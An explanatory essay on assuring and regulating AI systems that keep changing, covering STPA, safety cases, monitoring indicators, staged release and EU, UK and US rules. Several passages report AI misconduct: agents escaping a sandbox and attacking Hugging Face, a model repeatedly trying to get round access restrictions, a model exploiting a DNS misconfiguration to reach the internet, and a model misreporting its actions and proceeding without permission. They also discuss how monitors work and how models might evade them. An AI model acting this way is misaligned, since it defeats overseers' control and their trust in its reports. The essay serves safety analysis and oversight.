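The difficulty is worst for public chatbots. Developers can't use a list of accounts or a navigation system to determine whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous, so they use classifiers that are themselves trained networks. These classifiers may work well, but they don't give the kind of assurance that the bank's rules do.

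### Tracing interactions with STPA

Suppose the assistant orders a payment and the bank, on a busy day, takes 90 seconds to confirm it. After 60 seconds without a confirmation, the assistant sends the order again. The guard allows both orders because the payment is small and the account is on the list, so the bank pays the supplier twice. Both the bank and the assistant worked as their designers intended.

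Leveson developed a method for finding such interactions, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control instead of component failure. Roel Dobbe, who studies automated systems at Delft University of Technology, argued in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI needs this approach to safety. He thinks design choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe, so the analysis has to include the context of use, the people affected and the institutions around them.

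In the first of STPA's four steps, the analyst identifies the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. The manufacturer could lose money or the goodwill of its suppliers. The hazards are paying money it doesn't owe and leaving a debt unpaid after the due date. These hazards lead to the constraint that the system must pay each debt once and on time.

Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The finance manager sets the limits and gets a monthly report. The clerk approves the held payments and sees the bank statement. The assistant orders payments and receives confirmations. People and software appear on the same diagram because either can give an unsafe order.

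The analyst then takes each order and asks when it would be unsafe, using four prompts:

| The order "pay this invoice" | An unsafe case |
|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't give it | The goods have arrived and the invoice is due |
| The assistant gives it | The invoice is fake, or the company has already paid it |
| The assistant gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The warehouse has not yet confirmed the delivery |
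| The payment stops too soon or goes on too long | A monthly payment continues after the contract ends |

Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe order could arise. Often whoever gives the order has a wrong picture of what they control, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. The assistant pays twice because it treats a slow confirmation as a failed payment. The clerk approves a fake invoice because her screen shows the supplier's name but not the account number.

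These explanations suggest how to prevent double payments. The assistant can attach the invoice number to every order, and the bank can reject a second order with the same number. A faster connection to the bank would only make double payments rarer.

Some evidence suggests that STPA finds problems other methods miss. Leveson has described a comparison by the US Electric Power Research Institute in which teams used different methods to analyse a control system from a nuclear plant. The organisers did not tell the teams about a real accident, and only the STPA team found the sequence of events behind it. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one system, and the account comes from Leveson, who invented STPA.

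The evidence for AI is thinner. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to a published sketch of a safety case for an advanced model and derived a list of unsafe orders. He found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommended it as a check on existing practices such as capability thresholds. He wrote that the leading AI companies did not at the time describe in detail any structured way of identifying hazards. His exercise shows that analysts can use STPA on such a system, but not how many accidents they would prevent by doing so.

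STPA gives no failure rate, and its diagram contains only the connections the analyst knows about. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an analyst who had drawn the agents' shared service might have asked what the agents could pass to one another through it, but the diagram would not have included their message board. Language models also make the last step open-ended, because nobody can list all the reasons why a model might pay a strange invoice, the way an engineer can for a thermostat that switches on the heating at the wrong time. STPA is therefore better for finding which orders need a limit than for predicting which ones the model will get wrong.

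### Writing down the assumptions and watching them

The manufacturer now wants to know how safe it is to let the clerk approve payments to new accounts. Suppose tests suggest that 1 in 100 of the new accounts the assistant proposes belongs to a fraudster, and that the clerk catches nine out of ten of these. The share of such payments that reach a fraudster is then:

1/100 × 1/10 = 1 in 1,000

Both numbers can change after the test. A safety case for a real product may depend on dozens of such assumptions, and a reader can't tell from the document which of them are still true.

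UL 4600, published in 2020, is a safety standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products. Philip Koopman led the original drafting. The standard does not prescribe particular road tests. It asks makers for a safety case and for measurements from the road, called safety performance indicators, that are linked to the claims in that case. Each indicator has a threshold, and crossing it means that a claim is false or has lost its support, even if nobody has been hurt. For instance, a maker that claims its cars detect pedestrians early enough to stop can record how often a car first detects a pedestrian only when it is too close to stop. Each late detection counts against the claim, even though the pedestrian is usually on the pavement and nothing happens.

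The manufacturer's version could look like this:

- The claim is that at most 1 in 1,000 payments to new accounts goes to a fraudster.
- It assumes that the clerk catches at least 90% of the fraudulent accounts.
- As an indicator, the finance manager plants 20 fake invoices a month among the payments awaiting approval, and counts how many the clerk approves. Airports test the people who watch X-ray screens in a similar way, by inserting pictures of weapons.
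- If she approves five or more, the company stops paying new accounts through the assistant until the manager has found out why.

A clerk who still catches 90% will approve five or more in about 4% of months by chance, while one who has slipped to 50% will do so in more than 99%. The indicator is worse at detecting a moderate decline. If the clerk catches 70%, fraud is three times as common as the company claims, but the alarm doesn't go off in about a quarter of months. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but interrupt the business more often.

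The planted invoices also have to resemble real fraud. If criminals start phoning the clerk before sending an invoice, she may catch all 20 planted invoices and miss the real fraud. The manager needs a separate indicator for the other assumption, that only 1 in 100 proposed accounts is fraudulent.

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced an indicator with a fixed response. Help Net Security reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system raising a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. A response within an hour would have been fast enough in July, but too slow for the malicious package that an Anthropic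 model published by mistake.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York, proposes a way to combine such pieces in one safety case, which should be balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means weighing safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. "Integrated" means connecting technical evidence about the model to the social setting in which people use it. "Grounded" means keeping established safety practices, such as attention to context and more scrutiny for greater risks. For the manufacturer, a good score on an invoice-reading test would be only one piece of evidence, and the case would also have to cover the clerk, the suppliers and whoever bears the loss. The paper illustrates its structure with examples but gives no evidence that companies using it have fewer accidents.

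A safety case can also be useless. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. McDermid and colleagues include the accident among their case studies. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that it missed the main dangers and that the people who produced it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They wrote down their assumptions, but nobody tried to find out whether they were false.

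### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

A training run is hard to assess because the model keeps changing. This mattered less when a half-trained model could do little harm, but models now use tools during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and whatever behaviour earned a high score is strengthened. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, especially because risks now emerge during development.

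OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company calls an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledges that making a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

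Several of the guidelines link the document to specific actions. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, explains that several senior managers would review the case and each could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds for this that block further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release.

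An automatic pause is an improvement on the events of July, when people received warnings but did not understand what they meant. The central argument is much harder to supply. *Safety Cases*, a paper from March 2024, listed sixteen arguments that a developer might use and rated them on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None received full marks on all three, but monitoring was among the highest rated.

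By 18 November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. Two days earlier it had signed agreements with four outside organisations to complement them. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months to assess these claims:

- Training did not reward subversion, which means working covertly against the developer's intentions.
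- Strong tests and red teaming do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If the monitors would miss the reasoning behind subversion, a record with no known attempts might mean only that nobody noticed them. The arrangement does let outsiders look for weaknesses in OpenAI's argument, and OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz objects that the assessors have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

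### Releasing in stages

AI developers can build evidence gradually, as aircraft makers do, by letting a few people use a product before everyone does. OpenAI now has three stages (research, internal use and external release) and reviews safety before moving from one to the next.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for long periods, which staff were trying out under supervision. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction on what they could reach, but this one often kept trying to get round it. The tests before internal use had not revealed this behaviour. Some of the model's steps looked acceptable individually but added up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. When staff replayed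 a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and those they missed were minor. The company then restored limited access.

Stages work well for frequent failures. Suppose a flaw harms somebody once in 1,000 uses of a chatbot. A trial of 10,000 uses would harm about ten people and almost certainly expose the flaw. Full release to 10 million uses a day would harm 10,000 people on the first day. For rarer flaws, the chance of seeing at least one case falls quickly:

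| How often the flaw causes harm | Trial of 10,000 uses | Trial of 1 million uses | First day of full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | almost certain | almost certain | almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million uses | 1% | 63% | almost certain |
| 1 in 100 million uses | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

At full release, a flaw that causes harm once in 100 million uses will do so about every ten days. That matters little if the harm is a wrong train time. But trials will probably not reveal a flaw this rare, so if each case could kill thousands of people, the first sign of the flaw will be a catastrophe.

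Even these figures are optimistic, since they assume that someone reports every harm immediately. If the developer learns of only one case in ten, the chance that a million uses will reveal the one-in-a-million flaw falls from 63% to 10%. A two-week trial can't reveal harm that takes three months to appear, such as the effect of bad advice about medicines. The first users may also be unusually careful, and a criminal who finds a weakness during the trial may wait to exploit it until more people are exposed.

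Some releases, such as publishing a model's weights, can't be undone, so the developer needs most of the safety evidence beforehand. The developer can first offer the model through its own servers for six months and will learn about many ordinary failures that way, but this trial can't include the copies that people will retrain after downloading the weights.

Stages also assume that the danger starts with release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

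### Reporting incidents and withdrawing products

Rare disasters often have milder predecessors. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a hill in Virginia on its way to Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill after misunderstanding the same instructions. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential reporting scheme for the whole industry, which now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

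The scheme depends on people reporting mistakes that hurt nobody. In AI, these would include an agent's failed attempt to leave its sandbox. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz similarly argues that OpenAI's guidelines should count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons. Reports of near misses can't give a reliable rate, because nobody knows how many go unreported, but they can show that a particular sequence of events is possible before it kills someone.

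A report is of little use to a developer who can't stop the product. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission. Stopping a product is harder once customers depend on it. If the manufacturer's clerk has moved to another job, switching off the assistant immediately leaves nobody to pay the suppliers. The manufacturer can make sure it is still able to switch the assistant off by having someone process a batch of invoices by hand every month.

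Withdrawal also doesn't undo what has already happened. A bank may be unable to recover the money from a fraudster's account. A model can leave traces in other models if a developer has used it to write training data or grade answers. OpenAI's guidelines therefore call for developers to track such uses, so they can remove the effects if the model later turns out to be misaligned.

### Controls at different times and levels

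So far the manufacturer has a mixture of measures that different people would carry out at different times. A framework by McDermid and colleagues helps to find what is missing. They wrote it for Engineering X, an international programme that the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation set up, and it traces how the causes of complexity lead to failures of a whole system. They group safety controls into three kinds. Applied to the payments assistant, these might be:

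| Kind of control | Examples |
|---|---|
| Design-time | The approved list, the payment limits, the STPA analysis, rejecting repeated invoice numbers |
| Managerial | Deciding who may change the list, giving the clerk enough time to check, naming someone who can switch the assistant off |
| Operation-time | The planted invoices, the daily comparison with the bank statement, pausing payments after an alarm |

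The manufacturer could easily have bought everything in the first row and overlooked the second. A clerk who has ten minutes to check 32 difficult payments is a weak safeguard, however good the software is.

The framework also has three layers: governance (including regulation), the management of individual systems, and technical tasks. The governance layer covers dangers that a company using a system can't see on its own. Suppose 10,000 firms use the same assistant, and an update makes it pay every invoice five days late. Each firm notices a small delay at most, but a supplier whose customers all use the assistant may be unable to pay its staff. Only the assistant's developer, a bank or a regulator could see the pattern.

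McDermid and colleagues found that existing controls are effective where people use them, but growing complexity threatens all three kinds of control. They based their framework on accidents in several industries and consultation with practitioners, and describe it as initial. In two workshops, participants from 20 countries found it broadly helpful. This suggests the framework is a useful checklist, but doesn't show that it makes systems safer.

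### Can a monitor catch what nobody foresaw?

Continuous assurance may seem only to postpone the problem. People design each monitor to catch particular failures, so the list of monitors can be as incomplete as the list of tests. Mowshowitz similarly objects to "the enumeration pattern" in the part of OpenAI's guidelines on remaining risks, by which he presumably means listing the risks one can think of and treating the list as complete.

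OpenAI's evidence for its own monitors is open to this objection. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the records of the July attack through its new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But the system's designers already knew about the attack, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch a new one.

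A case from September is better evidence. A model in training found a mistake in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and used the mistake to reach the live internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI had foreseen that a model might reach the internet somehow, but it had evidently not foreseen this particular gap, or it would have closed it.

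A monitor can therefore detect some unforeseen failures if it checks for an outcome instead of a cause. A smoke alarm works whether the fire began with a candle or a faulty toaster. The manufacturer can compare its bank statement with its list of debts every evening. This will reveal any wrong payment, whatever its cause, but only after the money has gone. The check on invoice numbers happens before payment but catches only repeated invoices, so the manufacturer needs both checks.

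Monitors that look for anything unusual also produce many false alarms. Suppose a developer's agents take 10 million actions a day, one of which is dangerous, and a monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the harmless ones. Staff would get 10,000 false alarms a day and at most one real alarm. OpenAI deals with this by screening in layers. A check that takes little compute looks for patterns in the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and its use of tools, and people see only what remains. Each layer may discard the real alarm along with the false ones.

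Someone still has to think of an outcome before it can be checked. The evening check would not reveal that suppliers had learned from the assistant's prompt payments to raise their prices. A capable model might also learn to avoid the monitors, which partly depend on the reasoning it writes down. OpenAI now measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment, because a model that cheats without mentioning it is harder to catch.

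The objection is right about harms that nobody would recognise in time or that are complete before anyone can respond. Only restrictions set in advance help with those. Most of the manufacturer's possible losses are of neither kind. The manufacturer can let the assistant risk a £200 mistake, because it can find the mistake the same evening and change the rules the next day. It should not let the assistant send a payment large enough to bankrupt the company, however closely somebody is watching.

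## How laws and company policies handle systems that keep changing

The manufacturer set its own limits for the payments assistant and can drop them at any time. A law can make such limits compulsory, and a developer that publishes them in a safety policy at least risks embarrassment if it abandons them. Laws and policies differ in whether they require a developer to show safety once or to maintain it. British road law does both, since a driver who passes the driving test may never have to take another, but a car must be tested every year from the age of three.

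### Reassessment under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts heavy duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against requirements such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Providers do this assessment themselves for recruitment and most of the other high-risk uses the Act lists.

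The first of these duties were due in August 2026. An amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as lifts and toys, that other EU safety laws already cover.

A provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose. For example, a firm that sells a program for ranking applicants for warehouse jobs would need a new assessment if it adapted the program to decide which employees to dismiss, but not if it changed the colour of the screen. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider described in the first assessment don't count as substantial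 modifications.

Now suppose applicants start using chatbots to write their letters, and the program, which favours well-written letters, gets worse at finding good workers. Nobody has modified the program, so nothing triggers a new assessment. The Act relies instead on monitoring, which requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life. They must also report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, but a gradual decline in the program's rankings may never produce one. Kolt and colleagues point out that regulators still have to work out what the data mean and whether to act on them.

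The Act also largely exempts high-risk systems already on sale when the duties begin, until someone significantly changes their design. The owner of an older system therefore has a reason to avoid such changes, even ones that would make it safer.

### Large models and small modifications

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

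OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a more detailed code of practice, which comes much closer to treating safety as something to maintain. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before release and revise the report if they have reason to think its argument no longer holds. For their most capable models, they update it at least every six months.

It is less clear who maintains it once another company alters the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, that company normally takes on the developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third as much computing as the original training. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each word or part of a word. If the model has 100 billion weights, then fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of 500 words each takes about:

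6 × 100 billion × 6,000 × 500 = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is almost two million times less than the threshold, but 6,000 examples of insecure code were enough to make GPT-4o recommend that AI enslave humans. The threshold spares thousands of small firms from duties they could not meet, but the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much its behaviour has changed.

Kolt and colleagues think the Act's definition of systemic risk largely leaves out unpredictable and cascading harm, because it refers to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects. They are right about unpredictable harm, but the definition also refers to risks that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain", which describes cascades fairly well.

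### Approving changes before anyone makes them

For medical devices that change often, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes in advance. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. Since 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will make and test them, and assesses their risks and benefits. The manufacturer can then make those changes without applying again.

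For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that detects broken wrists in X-rays might let the manufacturer retrain it every three months on images from more hospitals, as long as each new version still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a test set. The plan would not cover training it to detect tumours. In terms of P(v, c), the FDA would have approved every future version v that passes the test, without seeing any of them.

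The details of the test matter a great deal. If the plan only required each version to be at most one percentage point worse than the last, a program that started at 95% could fall to 87% after eight updates. A fixed minimum prevents this. Repeated attempts are another problem. Suppose a version that is slightly too poor has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the engineers try 20 such versions, each with an independent chance, the probability that at least one passes is:

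1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The plan therefore has to limit the number of attempts or require fresh X-rays for each one.

Britain may adopt the method. *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, released on 10 September, advises the government on future rules. According to Mondaq, the sixth of its 44 recommendations covers such plans, and together the recommendations shift the emphasis from initial approval to monitoring throughout a device's life. Another recommends that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers specify who is responsible for each risk control. This would help with changes that manufacturers can't schedule, such as a hospital replacing its X-ray machines. The recommendations are not yet law, and the government has not said how it would implement them.

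Such a plan can work even when nobody can foresee what a change will do, as long as the test would reveal the bad effects. Nobody needs to understand how retraining altered the fracture program's weights, because the program does only one thing and doctors can check whether it still does it well. A general-purpose chatbot is much harder to test, because retraining it to write code can also change its medical advice. The developer could add medical questions to the test, and then legal and financial ones, but the list would have no natural end.

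Developers may also make new kinds of changes. A plan written in early 2023, for example, might not have covered giving a chatbot long-term memory. A cautious plan would require a full assessment of every unlisted change, but for the most advanced models that could mean assessing nearly every major release, so the plan would save little work.

### What frontier developers have promised

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Because each report covers models already in use as well as new ones, Anthropic has to reconsider its earlier judgements even when it has released no new models.

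The same version dropped a promise to stop development if safeguards were inadequate. A pause now depends partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors. A series of reports could therefore show the risk rising without obliging the company to stop, though it may choose to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. But nobody outside the company could have required this delay, or can require a longer one.

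In September Amodei also committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators can follow a model while it changes, which is an advantage over testers who see only the finished version. But the company chooses them and decides how long they stay. OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research, for example, lasts four months.

Illinois will require annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. Claude Fable 5.2 appeared ten weeks after the previous version. At that pace, a year's audit would cover about five versions, most of them already superseded. Annual audits are therefore better suited to checking whether a company followed its procedures, such as running the tests it promised and acting on alarms, than to certifying any particular model.

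California may go further. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released an expert panel's proposals, which include independent verification during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. The state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The legislature would have to pass new laws for the proposals to take effect.

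### Evidence before release and the power to stop

A committee of British MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published similar proposals on the same day. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. AISI tests models only with the developers' cooperation, and nothing guarantees that anyone will act if AISI and a developer disagree about safety. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that developers use different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

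SCL reports that the committee wants to require developers of designated high-risk systems to produce evidence for their safety claims before deployment and let independent evaluators examine the systems. Developers would have to repeat the assessment after any material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use. Because it includes changes in use, this requirement is broader than the EU's "substantial modification". If millions of people started using an unchanged chatbot as a therapist, the developer might have to reassess it, but someone would first have to notice the change.

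A new regulator, separate from AISI, could pause dangerous training, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend services. But the committee notes that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, so a British regulator might be able to suspend a chatbot in Britain but could hardly stop a training run in California. It also could not recall a model whose weights people had already downloaded, so the committee wants stronger safeguards for such releases.

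The government had been less supportive of such powers. In April a minister told Parliament that the vast majority of AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By September the government had rejected a power to switch off models in an emergency, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement that people must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong and that independent experts should check developers' work. But for now, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* presents AISI's evaluations as an offer to companies, not a requirement.

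### Rules that schedule their own revision

A rule about changing systems can go out of date. In 2010 Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term "planned adaptation" for regulation that prepares for this. Lawmakers commit to reviewing a rule and arrange for someone to gather the evidence the review will need.

A law can make officials review a rule on a schedule, but the schedule doesn't determine what they decide. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has to review its air quality standards every five years in light of new research. Its annual limit for fine particles was 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air in 1997, 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. The agency has often missed its deadlines, and in 2025, under a new administration, it asked a court to strike down the latest limit.

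The AI Act has the first half of planned adaptation, since the Commission must regularly review the list of high-risk uses and can amend parts of the Act without starting again. Kolt and colleagues say it is unclear what information would lead the EU to add a use to the list or remove one. They don't necessarily regard this as a defect, because legislators who try to specify every contingency will miss some. They add that rules that are easy to change are also easy to abolish, and their examples include President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

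Their case for adaptive regulation starts from the fact that harm can spread through connected systems. By the time regulators have complete evidence, it may be too late to act effectively, as when a border is closed after an epidemic has spread. The damage from delay can grow multiplicatively, while the burden of acting early often grows only additively.

Suppose a flaw in a widely used agent has cost 100 companies £10,000 each, and a precaution that would stop further losses costs £2 million a week. Acting now, instead of spending ten weeks gathering evidence, means paying for ten extra weeks of the precaution, or £20 million. If the number of affected companies doubles every week, it will reach 102,400 after ten weeks, with total losses of about £1 billion. If the flaw instead affects another 100 companies each week, total losses will be only £11 million, and waiting is cheaper. The argument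 for acting early is strong for agents that can pass a problem to one another and weak for a factory's weld inspector. Kolt and colleagues accept this, and treat how connected systems are as a central consideration.

Howell (2024), in *The AI ecosystem is complex and dynamic*, also starts from complexity but is more cautious about regulation. She says European and American rules manage only risks that have already been identified. She wants regulators to be humble about what their rules can achieve and to let developers adjust their models during deployment. The possibility of surprises is a good reason for regulators not to promise too much, but it doesn't justify waiting to act if the harm would compound or be impossible to undo.

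Regularly revising a rule may not help if it covers the wrong system. Judge and Elahi discuss the British power cut of August 2019 in *Regulation fit-for-complexity*. The grid's technical response worked as intended, and customers had power back in about 45 minutes. But the cut tripped the control systems of 60 commuter trains, half of which needed a technician to restart them, and railway companies cancelled 371 services. A regulator responsible only for the grid could have revised its rules every year without examining how trains respond to a power cut.

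Companies also adapt to the rules. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that fixed risk categories encourage them to design products that avoid the stricter categories, which moves harm elsewhere. For instance, a firm might stop selling software for ranking job applicants and sell a general assistant instead, leaving employers to ask it for rankings. The AI Act partly covers this, because an employer who uses a general system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, though a small employer may not know that. The danger is plausible, but the paper offers little evidence of how often it happens.

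### Certainty, cost and capture

Companies have reasonable objections to rules that keep changing or never stop applying. A firm that spends three years developing a medical product needs to know what it will have to prove at the end. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, report that people in the technology sector worry that excessive regulation could stifle innovation, because AI is never released in a final version. If every update needed official approval, a developer might have to wait weeks to fix a security flaw.

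A change control plan partly addresses this objection because the manufacturer knows in advance which updates it can make and how to test them. A scheduled review is also easier to prepare for than a sudden one. The Omnibus postponed duties only days before they were due to start, after careful firms had already spent money to comply.

Continuing duties can also take a lot of staff time. If each update needs an assessment that takes five working days, a firm that updates its product once a year can easily manage, but one that updates every two weeks would need 130 days a year, more than half of one employee's working year. It might respond by updating less often, which could leave known faults in place for longer. In *Taming Leviathan*, Kingman and Vadera (2026) cite survey figures suggesting that the smallest British firms spend about 18 times as much time per employee on regulation as medium-sized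 ones. They add that governments are too ready to create new rules because the costs fall outside departments' own budgets.

Those figures are for regulation in general. They are a good argument against making a small firm repeat a full assessment after every minor update, but a much weaker one against continuing duties for a developer whose chatbot has a billion users. Kingman and Vadera also want governments to revisit existing rules. Planned adaptation can help with this, because a scheduled review may remove a duty that has proved useless.

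Regulatory capture is harder to prevent, because an adaptive rule leaves more to the judgement of regulators and auditors, who may come to favour the companies they oversee. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers so that the developers would keep working with them, according to CalMatters. Newsom's panel suggests that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself. In Britain, a House of Lords committee recommended in 2024 that the government protect its AI institute against capture, Burges Salmon reports.

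The FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and a congressional investigation after the two crashes found that this had weakened the agency's oversight. Companies can influence fixed rules too, while legislators are writing them, and a bad rule with no review date may last for decades. Regulators can limit their own discretion by publishing in advance what will trigger a reassessment. If five serious incidents in a month require one, outsiders can tell when a regulator has failed to do it, provided that somebody other than the company counts the incidents.
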